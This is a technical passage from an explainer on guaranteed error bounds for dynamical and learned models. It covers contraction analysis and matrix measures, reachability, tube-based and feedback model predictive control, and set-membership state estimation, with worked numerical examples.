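The third claim requires a limit on the one-step error at every state and action the proof covers, including those between the recorded ones. Suppose every such point lies within a distance r of a recorded point, and the error at the recorded points is at most e. Moving from a recorded point to a nearby one changes the model's output by at most L_model·r and the real system's by at most L_system·r, where L_model and L_system are their Lipschitz constants. The error at any covered point is therefore at most e + (L_model + L_system)·r. This bound leaves out noise for simplicity.

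If each variable ranges over a length of 1, a grid of recordings with ten evenly spaced values per variable puts every point within 0.05 of a recording, measured by the largest difference in any one variable. With both constants at 1.2, the error between recordings could be 0.12 larger than at the recordings, even if the model fits every recording perfectly. The error bound must add this 0.12 at every step, and later steps multiply it. A drone with 12 state variables and four inputs would need 10¹⁶ recordings even for a grid this coarse. The problem is much smaller if the network only has to learn a small correction to known equations.

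Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, though the result is often far too large. Data alone can't give such a limit for the real system, which may change more sharply between recordings, so the limit has to come from physics or an assumption. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) similarly warns that a learned model's measured stretching factor below 1 suggests that errors won't explode on the data examined, but does not certify a Lipschitz constant below 1.

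*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves the same kind of error bound for latent rollouts, using the learned model's constant, but the bound applies to distances between latent states. To show that a drone won't hit a wall, an engineer also needs a sound bound on how those distances relate to the drone's real position.

A worst-case bound that covers every allowed action still holds when the controller changes, as long as the system stays within the region the bound covers. Designers can build a network to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, but that doesn't make the real system less sensitive.

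## When do errors shrink instead of growing?

Errors shrink when a system contracts, meaning that the distance between any two of its trajectories falls at a known exponential rate or faster. In the error recursion, this is the case where L is below 1 and the bound levels off. For systems that move continuously, the matrix measure replaces L. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii independently introduced this measure in 1958 to get better error bounds for differential equations, according to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem with a Complete Validated Algorithm* (Zhang and Yap, 2025).

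### From a factor to a rate

Take a linear system whose state x changes at the rate Ax. Over a short time h, the difference d between two trajectories becomes roughly d + hAd, or (I + hA)d, where I is the identity matrix. The norm ‖I + hA‖ is the largest factor by which this can stretch d. The matrix measure μ is the growth of that factor per unit of time as h approaches zero from above:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h.

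A short step therefore stretches distances by a factor of at most about 1 + hμ. If disturbance and model error together add at most ε per unit of time, the error recursion becomes

e(t + h) ≤ (1 + hμ)·e(t) + hε.

Letting h go to zero gives, for negative μ,

e(t) ≤ exp(μt)·e(0) + (ε/|μ|)·(1 − exp(μt)).

The first term is the starting error, which fades. The second rises towards ε/|μ| and never exceeds it, so with μ = −1 and ε = 0.1 the disturbances contribute at most 0.1 over any horizon. For positive μ, the same steps give a second term of (ε/μ)·(exp(μt) − 1), which grows exponentially, but the bound can still be useful over a short horizon.

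In a nonlinear system the matrix varies with the state, so the Jacobian, the matrix of the system's local slopes, takes its place. The bound holds if μ is an upper limit on the Jacobian's matrix measure at every state between the two trajectories.

### A spiral

Let A be the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (−10, −1). Over one time unit, the trajectories of x′ = Ax circle the origin about 1.6 times while moving inwards, and the distance between any two of them shrinks to 0.37 of its starting value.

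A cruder bound uses the norm of A, which is √101, or about 10.05. It allows distances to grow by a factor of exp(10.05), about 23,000, in one time unit. The bound is this loose because the norm measures how fast a difference changes, regardless of whether the change stretches the difference or only turns it. For example, the difference (1, 0) changes at the rate (−1, −10), a speed of 10.05. The component along the difference is −1, which shortens it, and the perpendicular component of −10 only turns it.

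Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, point out that a bound based on such a constant must grow exponentially with the horizon because the constant is always positive. The matrix measure, however, can be negative. For straight-line distance, it is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. In the spiral, the 10 and the −10 cancel in this average, so the matrix measure is −1.

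The value of μ depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, which suits boxes, μ is the largest row total. A row's total is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries.

| Method | Rate | Allowed stretch after one time unit |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of A, straight-line distance | 10.05 | 23,000 |
| Matrix measure, largest coordinate difference | 9 | 8,100 |
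| Matrix measure, straight-line distance | −1 | 0.37 |

### Choosing the distance

In well-chosen coordinates, the spiral describes a weight on a lightly damped spring, an example that Neumaier (1993) works through in *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*. With a mass of 1, a damping of 2 and a stiffness of 101, measuring errors by straight-line distance in position and velocity gives μ ≈ +49. That bound allows errors to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹ per time unit, although the spring is stable.

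The weight's velocity v swings about ten times as far as its position x. Neumaier's recipe replaces v with (v + x)/10, which gives the spring exactly the same matrix as the spiral, with μ = −1. If the unknown force is at most 0.1, his bound on the position error settles at 0.01. The worst force within this limit can push the weight about 0.0064 off course, so the bound is about 1.6 times too wide, however long the prediction runs.

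Zhang and Yap cite a theorem that a change of coordinates can bring μ for a fixed matrix arbitrarily close to the largest real part of the matrix's eigenvalues, but never below it. A linear system with a fixed matrix therefore contracts in some coordinates exactly when it is stable.

Errors can also grow temporarily in the original coordinates. If the predicted position of the spring is wrong by 0.01, the velocity is wrong by about 0.086 a quarter of a swing later, even though the error in the new coordinates has shrunk throughout. Neumaier warns that very lopsided coordinates magnify the starting error too much. He also expects substantial overestimation in large nonlinear systems whose best coordinates change a lot along the way. His paper contains the theory but no numerical tests.

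### Distances that vary from place to place

Sometimes no single change of scale is enough. A population x that changes at the rate x(1 − x) approaches 1 from any positive start, but small populations spread apart at first. If x starts between 0.1 and 0.2, it is between 0.45 and 0.65 after two time units, so the uncertainty has doubled. After five, it is between 0.94 and 0.97. In ordinary distance, the largest rate at which nearby populations separate is +0.8 for x between 0.1 and 1. Using that rate throughout gives a width of 5.5 after five time units, while the true width is 0.03.

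Now let y = 1/x. The equation becomes y′ = 1 − y, and differences in y shrink at a rate of exactly 1 everywhere. Measuring distance in y makes the scale depend on x, so the same difference in population counts for more when the populations are small.

Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine built a general theory on rulers of this kind in the late 1990s. Their ruler is a metric, a matrix M that can vary with the state and assigns a squared length dᵀMd to each small difference d. With J for the Jacobian and Ṁ for the rate at which M changes along the trajectory, a region is contracting if

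JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ

is negative definite by a fixed margin, which means that all these squared lengths shrink. In the population example M is 1/x⁴ and the expression comes to −2M, so squared lengths shrink at rate 2 and lengths at rate 1. Contraction itself was an older idea. As Aminzare and Sontag (2014) recount, several mathematicians had discovered it independently, but it attracted much attention in control theory only after Lohmiller and Slotine's work. According to *Stochastic Contraction in Riemannian Metrics* (2013), the contraction of some systems is visible only in a metric that depends on the state.

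Zhang and Yap use the same trick in a current program that computes guaranteed bounds. The program replaces each variable with a power of itself, as in y = 1/x, choosing the powers so that the matrix measure of the current box has a suitable value. It then computes the bound in the new variables and converts it back. The conversion takes a lot of computing, so the program skips it wherever the matrix measure is already negative. The program does not use Lohner's rotating axes, though they say it could.

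They also prove that the program always finishes with a final box narrower than the width the user requested, if a solution exists for the whole period from every starting state. They know of no earlier program with such a proof. To achieve this, the program may shrink the starting box. If a system stretches distances a thousandfold over the period, a final width of 0.01 requires a starting width of about 0.00001, and the guarantee then covers only that small box.

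### From one simulation to a reachable set

Maidens and Arcak turn these bounds into reachable sets. Their program simulates one trajectory from the centre of a ball of starting states and carries the ball along. At each time step it does the following:

- It encloses everywhere the ball could go during the step, using a rough limit on the system's speed.
- It finds an upper limit c on the matrix measure in that region.
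- It multiplies the ball's radius by exp(c·h), where h is the length of the step, and adds a limit on the simulation's numerical error.

Because the rate is local, the ball can grow in one region and shrink in the next. Maidens and Arcak tested this on an electronic oscillator whose matrix measure is positive in part of its cycle. The ball expanded in that part, but the bound remained useful elsewhere. The computation took 158 seconds, while a version that also chose the best distance at every step gave tighter sets but took 7,979 seconds.

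The method also handled models of protein production with up to 200 state variables, far more than the tools in the recent competitions handled. But this comparison overstates the method's advantage, because other researchers had already proved that these models contract and had given a formula for the rate. Maidens and Arcak's method requires the user to supply a bound on the contraction rate, which is the hard part for most systems.

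A discrepancy function takes the starting distance between two trajectories and a time, and returns a limit on how far apart they can be by then. Earlier programs needed the user to provide this function. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (Fan and Mitra, 2015) introduced an algorithm that computes it during the analysis from local rates of convergence or divergence, with a separate exponential for each stretch of time. *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2* (Fan, Duggirala and colleagues, 2015) added the algorithm to the verification tool C2E2 and applied it to a model of engine control. A later version also picks the metric that gives the lowest rate, apparently with little extra computing time.

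Another weakness of a single rate is that the worst direction sets it for every direction. Suppose one variable shrinks at rate 5 and another, unconnected to it, grows at rate 0.1. After ten time units the ball is 2.7 times as wide in both directions, although the first variable's uncertainty has practically vanished. Arcak and Maidens (2017) reduce this overestimate in *Simulation-based reachability analysis for nonlinear systems using componentwise contraction properties* by dividing the variables into groups and bounding each group's convergence separately.

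### Contraction from feedback

The running example has a growth factor of 1.2, so its errors do not shrink without feedback. As with the neural controller earlier, feedback of −0.7 times the deviation from the planned trajectory lowers the factor to 0.5.

A control contraction metric is a metric in which some feedback can make every small difference between trajectories shrink. *Control Contraction Metrics, Robust Control and Observer Duality* (2014) is one paper on this method. The essential condition is that differences the input cannot reduce directly must shrink on their own.

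For example, let p be a car's error in position and v its error in velocity. The input is acceleration, which acts directly on v but not on p. The squared length p² + v² fails the condition because when v = 0, a position error does not change, and no input can reduce the length at that moment. The squared length p² + (v + p)² meets the condition. The input can reduce this length unless v = −p, and in that case the position error is already shrinking at rate 1.

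With a suitable metric, deviations from any trajectory the system can follow shrink at the same rate, so the controller needs no new proof for each planned trajectory. Planners use the resulting limit on the deviation to build a tube. But the guarantee assumes that the input can be as large as the correction requires. In the running example, |u| is at most 1, so even when the planned input is zero, the controller can't apply the full correction to a deviation above about 1.4.

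### Finding a metric and checking it

Lohmiller and Slotine acknowledge in *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* that the analysis relies on finding a suitable metric. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) notes that the inertia matrix can serve as the metric for certain mechanical systems, but calls it challenging to derive a formula for one for nonlinear systems in general. Engineers therefore search for metrics by computer.

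*Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics and SOS Programming* describes a way to search for a metric using sums of squares. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard, but writing the polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials proves it immediately. A computer can search for such a sum efficiently when the problem is small, but the search grows quickly. A metric with entries of degree 4 has 700 unknown coefficients for four state variables and about 142,000 for 12, as in a quadrotor. If the search fails, a metric may still exist outside the family of polynomials that the program tried.

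Fast contraction does not guarantee a narrow bound. Suppose a metric assigns an error in one direction up to ten times the length of an equal error in another. Converting the result back to ordinary distance can then make the bound ten times wider, so a metric with a third of the contraction rate but equal lengths in all directions may give a narrower bound. CV-STEM, a method covered in the 2021 tutorial, addresses this by minimising a bound on the final distance between disturbed and undisturbed trajectories.

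The contraction condition must hold at every state in the region, including those between samples. The trajectories must also stay in the region, which is part of what the engineer wants to prove. Neumaier avoids this circularity by assuming a limit on the error, say 0.5, and calculating the rate for all states within that limit. If the resulting error bound stays below 0.5 throughout the period, the assumption was justified. Otherwise, the program has to shorten the period or improve the approximation.

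### Learned models that have to contract

Designers can ensure that a neural network is a contraction regardless of what it learns, for example by scaling down each layer's weights until the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is below 1.

Another way is to build contraction into the form of the model. For example, a network can predict the rate of change as −x + W·s(x), where s is a function with slopes between 0 and 1 applied to each variable. In straight-line distance, the network's matrix measure is at most −1 + ‖W‖, so if training keeps ‖W‖ at or below 0.8, the network contracts at a rate of at least 0.2, whatever the data.

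These limits reduce accuracy even when the real system contracts. The spiral contracts at rate 1, but this network can't reproduce it because the circular motion requires weights of about 10. A network that must contract in ordinary distance also can't reproduce the spring when its state is described by position and velocity. A looser condition on the weights or a better metric would allow both systems, but the designer would have to find that metric before or during training.

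Some prediction error is unavoidable if the real system stretches distances more than the model can. If the system multiplies distances by 1.2 and the model by at most 0.9, as in the earlier example, the prediction errors for two states a distance D apart add up to at least 0.3D, however much data the designer collects.

A system with two stable states shows how this can invalidate a safety proof. Let x change at the rate x − x³. From any positive start it moves towards 1, and from any negative start towards −1. In a contracting model all predictions eventually come together, so for two starts on opposite sides of zero, at least one prediction ends up wrong by 1 or more. If the starting state can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the model's reachable set shrinks towards a single point while the real one grows to nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

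A calculation with a valid limit ε on the model's error would still be sound, because ε/|μ| would have to be at least 1. In practice, engineers might estimate ε from recordings that all start near x = 1, where a contracting model can fit very well, and the resulting bound would be narrow and false. The training procedure can't show that the real system contracts, so building contraction into a model is justified when physics or an independent proof shows it, as with a damped spring.

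### The limit set by chaos

In a chaotic system, the state stays within a bounded region, but trajectories that start close together typically separate exponentially. In a simple example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Each step also doubles any small uncertainty. If the starting value is uncertain by a millionth, the possible values cover the entire range after 20 steps. Predicting 20 steps further would require knowing the starting value about a million times more precisely.

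Choosing a different metric can't stop errors from growing in a chaotic system. Suppose that, everywhere in the region, a metric's lengths are between a and b times the ordinary ones. If distances in the metric never grew, ordinary distances could never exceed b/a times their starting value. But in a chaotic system, two trajectories that start close enough together will separate by more than any such factor. A different metric can therefore change the constant in front of the exponential and tighten a bound that grows too fast, but it can't reduce the bound's growth rate below the rate at which trajectories actually separate.

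The uncertainty stops growing once it fills the region. In the doubling example, the bound after 20 steps guarantees only that the number lies between 0 and 1. If every state in that range is safe, safety can still be proved for any horizon.

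## How much does it help to plan for later corrections?

In the running example, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, the predicted interval reached a radius of 18.7 after 20 steps because the controller fixed all its inputs in advance. A controller that measures x at every step can keep it within a much smaller range, but a proof can use that smaller range only if the prediction includes the controller's later reactions. Closed-loop prediction includes them by tracking every state the system could reach under a policy, which is a rule that sets each later input according to what has happened by then.

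Suppose the policy adds the feedback from the previous section, −0.7 times the deviation, to each planned input. The deviation e then follows e(next) = 0.5e + w. Since |w| is at most 0.1, a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 in magnitude, however long the prediction. The correction never exceeds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, out of an available input of 1.

A gentler correction of −0.3 instead of −0.7 would need more input. The deviation can then reach 1 and the correction 0.3, because small errors build up before the controller removes them. A correction of −1.2 cancels the whole deviation at every step, so only the newest disturbance of 0.1 remains and the correction is at most 0.12. These figures assume that the controller measures x exactly, and measurement noise makes strong corrections less attractive.

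Many controllers react by replanning. Model predictive control (MPC) computes a plan for the next N steps, applies only its first input, measures the new state and computes a new plan. Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the end of the plan moves forward with every step.

If each plan uses open-loop prediction, however, the program doesn't account for later replanning, so it has to find a single input sequence that works for every possible disturbance. If x must stay between −10 and 10, no such sequence exists for more than 16 steps, even from x = 0. An open-loop planner with a horizon of 20 would therefore find no safe plan, although the simple correction above keeps x within 0.2 of zero forever. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, warn that open-loop planning often badly underestimates the set of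 feasible trajectories.

### A separate response to every disturbance

Feedback min-max control looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. A policy can be any function of the state, so the search has infinitely many dimensions. In 1998 Pierre Scokaert and David Mayne reduced this search to a finite problem for linear systems with convex constraints and costs, where the allowed disturbances form a polytope. For these systems, it is enough to plan for sequences in which every disturbance is at a corner of the polytope. In the running example, the corners are +0.1 and −0.1.

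In a linear system, the controller can combine its planned responses to extreme disturbances to handle any disturbance between them. Suppose it would respond to a disturbance of +0.1 with an input of −0.12, and to −0.1 with +0.12. A disturbance of 0.05 is a mixture of three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second, so the controller can mix the inputs in the same proportions and apply −0.06. The resulting state is the same mixture of the two extreme states, so it stays within convex limits if both of them do.

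The program therefore plans a separate input sequence for each extreme disturbance sequence. It also needs a causality constraint, which requires two plans to use the same inputs for as long as their disturbances have been the same. Without this constraint, a plan could react to disturbances that have not happened yet.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With two extreme disturbances per step, 20 steps give 1,048,576 sequences, and the program has to compute almost as many inputs. A box of disturbances in 12 variables has 4,096 corners, so two steps give almost 17 million sequences.

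Kerrigan and Maciejowski chose a cost function that turns the problem into one linear program. Its solution is a piecewise linear function of the current state, which engineers can compute before the machine starts running. Doing this work in advance does not change the number of extreme sequences. For linear systems with limited inputs, Buerger, Cannon and Kouvaritakis avoid listing the sequences by solving the min-max problem with dynamic programming. Each iteration of their method takes time proportional to the horizon, so the exponential growth in computation comes from how the problem is formulated and can sometimes be avoided.

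### A tube around one plan

Tube-based MPC gives up the search for the best policy. It fixes the correction in advance and optimises a single plan, called the nominal plan, which describes what the system would do without disturbances. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, describe a version for linear systems. For the running example, with x limited to between −10 and 10, the procedure is:

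1. Choose the correcting feedback, here −0.7 times the deviation.
2. Compute the set of possible deviations, here −0.2 to 0.2. This is the cross-section of the tube.
3. Tighten the constraints to leave room for the deviations and corrections. The nominal state z must stay between −9.8 and 9.8, and the nominal input v between −0.86 and 0.86.
4. Find the best nominal plan that satisfies the tightened constraints.
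5. Apply the first nominal input plus the correction, measure the state and return to step 4.

The program can do the first three steps once, before operation, because the deviation does not depend on the plan. Subtracting the nominal rule 1.2z + v from the real one leaves 1.2(x − z) − 0.7(x − z) + w, which does not contain v. The tightened limits account for all the uncertainty, so the planner solves an ordinary problem without disturbances. Raković and Mayne describe its complexity as only marginally higher than that of conventional MPC.

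A set is robust positively invariant if the system, under a given feedback, stays in it for every allowed disturbance. The smallest such set gives the narrowest tube with a constant cross-section. For a linear system with feedback matrix K it is, apart from possible boundary points,

W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …,

where W is the set of disturbances and B describes how the input affects the state. Each term is the remaining effect of a disturbance from one step further back. In the running example the terms have radius 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2.

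With several variables, a program usually can't add up infinitely many sets exactly. Raković and Mayne avoid this with feedback that cancels each disturbance completely within a fixed number of steps, so the sum has finitely many terms. They choose the feedback by solving an optimisation problem that limits how much of the room within the constraints it uses.

Their example is an object with a position and a velocity, each disturbed by up to 0.5 per step. The position may not exceed 1.85 or the velocity 2, and the input is limited to 2.4 in either direction. The published feedback coefficients remove each disturbance within four steps. These coefficients give a tube that extends 0.925 from its centre in position and 1 in velocity, with corrections of up to 0.88. The nominal plan must therefore stay within half of each state limit and can use only 63 per cent of the input. In return, the controller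 can plan 21 steps ahead without the tube widening.

### How replanning can run out of options

Replanning at every step does not guarantee that a feasible plan will exist at the next step. Suppose the running example has no disturbances, the planner's horizon is three steps, x must not exceed 10, and the planner tries to make x as large as possible.

From x = 4, the planner applies the full input of +1, and x rises to 5.8. It can do this because some three-step plan starting with that input keeps x at or below 10. The same is true at 5.8, so the planner applies +1 again and x rises to 7.96. From there, even the full input of −1 at every step gives 8.55, 9.26 and 10.11, so no feasible plan remains. Thus x will exceed the limit, even though every plan satisfied the constraints and the model was exact. The mistake was letting x go above 5, where the system moves away from zero faster than the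 input can push it back.

In his lecture slides *Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković (2016) warns that conventional MPC can be stable without disturbances but lose that stability when small ones appear, mainly because of constraints on the state. He advises engineers to design controllers to be robust instead of hoping they will be.

The usual solution is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states where a known policy can keep the nominal system forever without breaking the tightened constraints. In the running example with disturbances and a correction of −0.7, the nominal states from −4.3 to 4.3 form such a set. An input of −0.2z keeps z where it is, and at z = 4.3 this input uses all of the available 0.86. For larger systems, finding a terminal set can itself be hard.

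A terminal set gives recursive feasibility, meaning that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Suppose the current plan has nominal states z(0), …, z(N) and inputs v(0), …, v(N − 1), and z(N) is in the terminal set. After the controller applies the first input, the real state is somewhere in the tube around z(1), whatever the disturbance was. The controller can build a new plan by dropping the first input, keeping the other N − 1 and adding the terminal policy's input at the end. This plan is feasible because the inputs it keeps already satisfied the tightened constraints, and the added step starts in the terminal set and stays there. The same argument applies at each later step.

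A calculation over N steps therefore proves safety for an unlimited time. The planner may find a better plan than the shifted one but doesn't have to, so the controller can use the shifted plan if the optimisation doesn't finish in time.

The planner can also handle more measured states if the nominal plan does not have to start at the measured state. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) lets the optimisation choose the starting point, as long as the measured state lies within the tube around it. In the running example, a nominal plan that starts at 4.5 can never get back to 4.3, because even the full nominal input of −0.86 takes it to 4.54. But if the measured state is 4.5, the planner can start the nominal plan at 4.3 and treat the other 0.2 as a deviation. At 4.5, holding the state against the worst disturbance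 takes the full input of 1, so no controller could guarantee safety from any higher state.

### What the corrections cost

The corrections take up part of the input range, so the nominal plan can use only the rest. In the running example, a correction of −0.7 requires a part of the input range equal to 1.4 times the largest disturbance. The table shows the effect on the nominal plan.

| Largest disturbance | Radius of the tube | Input for corrections | Input left for the plan | Highest nominal state the plan can hold |
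|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The tube's radius is proportional to the disturbance and does not depend on the horizon. But at a disturbance of 0.7, the corrections use almost all of the input, and the controller can do little except stay near zero. Above about 0.83, no policy can keep the system within any limits, because the input is too weak to counter both the instability and the disturbances.

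The terminal set also restricts where the system can start. Kerrigan and Maciejowski note that if every plan has to end in the smallest invariant set, the region of possible starting states can be quite small. In the running example, that set is −0.2 to 0.2, and even the best policy can guarantee reaching it within three steps only from states up to about 2.0. They suggest instead using the largest set in which the fixed feedback works. With −0.7x as the input, this set extends to 1.43, where the feedback uses the full input of 1, and the system can then reach it within three steps from states up to 2.7. A longer horizon also enlarges the starting region but takes more computation.

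Too large a disturbance bound wastes input and space, while too small a bound makes the guarantee false. For example, suppose x is at 4.5 and a single disturbance is 0.15 instead of the assumed maximum of 0.1. Even with the full input, x moves to 4.55. From there, disturbances within the bound can carry it further and further away. The same violation near zero would be harmless, because the correction would soon bring x back into the tube.

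### Choosing the corrections together with the plan

A fixed correction can be too strong in some parts of a plan and too weak in others. The program could instead choose the feedback coefficients for every step, but the obvious way of doing this makes the problem non-convex. Non-convex problems are hard to search because an average of two acceptable solutions may be unacceptable.

Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, show that averaging two acceptable correction rules can produce an unacceptable one. Their example is the system x(next) = x + u + w, where the state x starts at zero, the input u satisfies |u| ≤ 3, and the disturbance w satisfies |w| ≤ 1. The first input is zero, the second is a times the current state, and the third is b times the state after that. The inputs stay within their limits if |a| ≤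 3 and |b(1 + a)| + |b| ≤ 3. Both a = −1, b = 3 and a = 3, b = 0.6 are acceptable, but their average, a = 1, b = 1.8, could require an input of 5.4. This happens because the later correction acts on a state that the earlier one has already changed, so the third input depends on the product of a and b.

They solve this by making each input depend on past disturbances instead of past states. The controller can calculate each disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted state from the measured state. In the example, the second input becomes m₁w(0) and the third m₂w(0) + m₃w(1), where w(0) and w(1) are the first two disturbances. The conditions are now |m₁| ≤ 3 and |m₂| + |m₃| ≤ 3. These conditions contain no products, so the problem is convex.

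Goulart and Kerrigan prove that for every policy that is a linear function of past and present states plus a constant, there is a disturbance policy that produces the same inputs, and vice versa. Open-loop plans and plans with a fixed linear correction are special cases of these policies. If the set of possible disturbances is a polytope, solving a single linear program of manageable size gives an acceptable policy. For 20 steps of the running example, the policy has 190 coefficients and 20 planned inputs, compared with about a million inputs for the min-max method. However, the min-max method can also find nonlinear policies, which may work from more starting states.

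System-level synthesis (SLS) also makes the inputs respond to disturbances, and it treats the effect of those disturbances on later states as something to optimise. For each disturbance at step j and each later step k, the program chooses how much of the disturbance remains in the state and how strongly the input reacts to it. In the running example these two numbers, s(k, j) and r(k, j), must satisfy

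s(k + 1, j) = 1.2·s(k, j) + r(k, j), with s(j + 1, j) = 1.

A correction of −0.7 gives s the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, while −1.2 gives 1, 0, 0. The program can also set different values for each disturbance, for example to make the tube narrower where the plan passes an obstacle. The radius of the tube at step k is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of s(k, j) over all earlier disturbances. Because the program tracks each disturbance separately and adds the effects, it avoids the repeated enclosure that causes wrapping. But the number of responses grows with the square of the horizon, reaching about 28 million pairs of steps for a horizon of 7,500.

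### Tubes for nonlinear and neural models

For a nonlinear system, SLS linearises the dynamics along the nominal plan, as many reachability tools do, and has to add the linearisation error to the disturbances. Many fast planners leave this error out, so their tubes are estimates rather than guaranteed bounds.

*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for linearization error. When the equations are known, the paper bounds this error using the second derivatives of the dynamics. Standard methods take the worst value of each derivative over the whole box of possible states and inputs. The paper's method moves from the centre of the box one coordinate at a time, so it takes each derivative's worst value over only the coordinates that have already moved. The resulting bound is never looser than the standard one, and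 took less than a millisecond to compute in their tests. For neural networks, the paper uses the linear bounds from CROWN.

The linearisation error and the tube's width depend on each other, so the solver alternates between improving the nominal plan, improving the corrections and recomputing the bounds. If it finds a solution that satisfies all the conditions at once, the tube is certain to contain every trajectory of the model.

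On a satellite with seven state variables, including the linearisation error made the tubes only 4 per cent wider. The tubes were still on average 20 per cent narrower than those from a 2025 method by Leeman and colleagues, which uses one estimate of the worst curvature for all states. On a six-variable quadrotor flying through obstacles for 40 steps, the tube's area in position was 91 per cent smaller than with a control contraction metric, and the quadrotor could take a more direct route. A contraction metric has to work over the whole state space, not just along one trajectory as the SLS tube does. When the interval tool immrax analysed the same quadrotor under the SLS controller, the sets it computed diverged after a few steps.

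The longest test had a planning horizon of 7,500 steps for this quadrotor, and the tube stayed bounded throughout. Another test had a horizon of 25 steps for 14 coupled quadrotors with 168 state variables in total. The table gives computing times for some of the systems.

| System | State variables | Time per solver iteration | Length of one control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 7 | 15 ms | 1,000 ms |
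| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 20 ms | 150 ms |
| Eight coupled quadrotors | 96 | 88 ms | 100 ms |
| Neural model of pushing a T-shaped block | 5 | 762 ms | 1,000 ms |

Each iteration fits within one control step, but the solver may need many, and the experiments allowed up to 100. At that limit, planning with the neural model would take over a minute. Fang and colleagues propose running one iteration per control step, starting from the previous result. This is common in MPC, but the containment theorem applies to a solution that satisfies all the conditions, and a single iteration may not produce one.

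The neural model took the most time, although it had only five state variables. Its tubes were on average 99 per cent larger than tubes computed without the linearisation error. Much of this extra width was necessary, because simulated trajectories left the smaller tubes but stayed inside the larger ones. Penalising linearisation error when choosing the plan reduced the widths by 8 per cent.

These tubes contain the trajectories of the learned model. Fang and colleagues do not account for the difference between the model and the real block, so the neural result is not yet a safety proof for a physical robot. The known equations also use a simple discrete-step approximation of continuous motion, and a proof about a real quadrotor would have to cover the approximation error too.

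Other recent methods are meant to include the learning error. *Pixels to Proofs* uses SLS to compute tubes from its probabilistic error bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a network that predicts both the next state and how much it might vary. The method truncates the predicted Gaussian noise to a bounded ellipsoid, then computes a tube with corrective feedback. The theorem that this tube contains the reachable set assumes that the real noise stays inside the ellipsoid, which the network estimates from data.

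## How much uncertainty do new measurements remove?

The corrections in the previous section assumed that the controller measures the state exactly. Real sensors have errors, and they may not measure every variable. But if designers can limit the sensor's error, each reading still rules out some states. Set-membership estimation uses this to keep track of every state the system could be in now. It repeats two steps:

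1. Predict: move the set through the dynamics and add the disturbance, as in any reachability calculation.
2. Correct: keep only the states that are consistent with the new reading and its error limit.

Suppose the running example, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w with |w| at most 0.1, has a sensor accurate to within 0.3. A reading gives an interval for x with a radius of 0.3. Prediction widens the radius to 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.46, and the next reading brings it back to 0.3 or less. If the predicted interval runs from 1.54 to 2.46, a reading of 2.0 narrows it to 1.7 to 2.3, which has a radius of 0.3. A reading of 2.5 means x is between 2.2 and 2.8, so the overlap with the predicted interval runs from 2.2 to 2.46 and has a radius of 0.13. Before the reading, we can guarantee only that the radius will be at most 0.3.

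Between readings, the interval grows as if there were no sensor. Its radius reaches about 1.49 just before each reading if readings come every five steps, and about 4.45 if they come every ten. But each reading resets the radius to at most 0.3, so the growth doesn't accumulate across gaps.

### Storing the intersection

With several variables, the program has to store an intersection of sets at every step. Schweppe (1968) acknowledged in *Recursive state estimation* that the smallest possible set is usually impractical to calculate. Schweppe used an ellipsoid that always contains the true state, with the tracking of an evasive target in mind. A reading of one quantity confines the state to a strip between two parallel planes. Cutting the ellipsoid with this strip leaves flat sides, so the program has to enclose the result in a new ellipsoid.

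Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) found that the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid when the starting error and all the disturbances and sensor errors share one limited budget for the whole period. The ellipsoid's centre and shape follow the equations of the Kalman filter, the standard statistical estimator for linear systems. Its size depends on the readings, because a reading far from the expected value proves that disturbances or errors have used up part of the budget, which leaves fewer possible states. Bertsekas and Rhodes considered separate limits at each moment more realistic, but their method gives only an enclosing ellipsoid for such limits.

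Boxes represent the intersection exactly if the sensor measures single coordinates, but not if it measures a combination such as x + y. Polytopes stay exact but can gain an enormous number of faces. From the early 2000s, researchers built zonotopic observers, programs that estimate the state using zonotopes and have to enclose each intersection in a new one. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) notes that these enclosures can become quite loose after many cycles.

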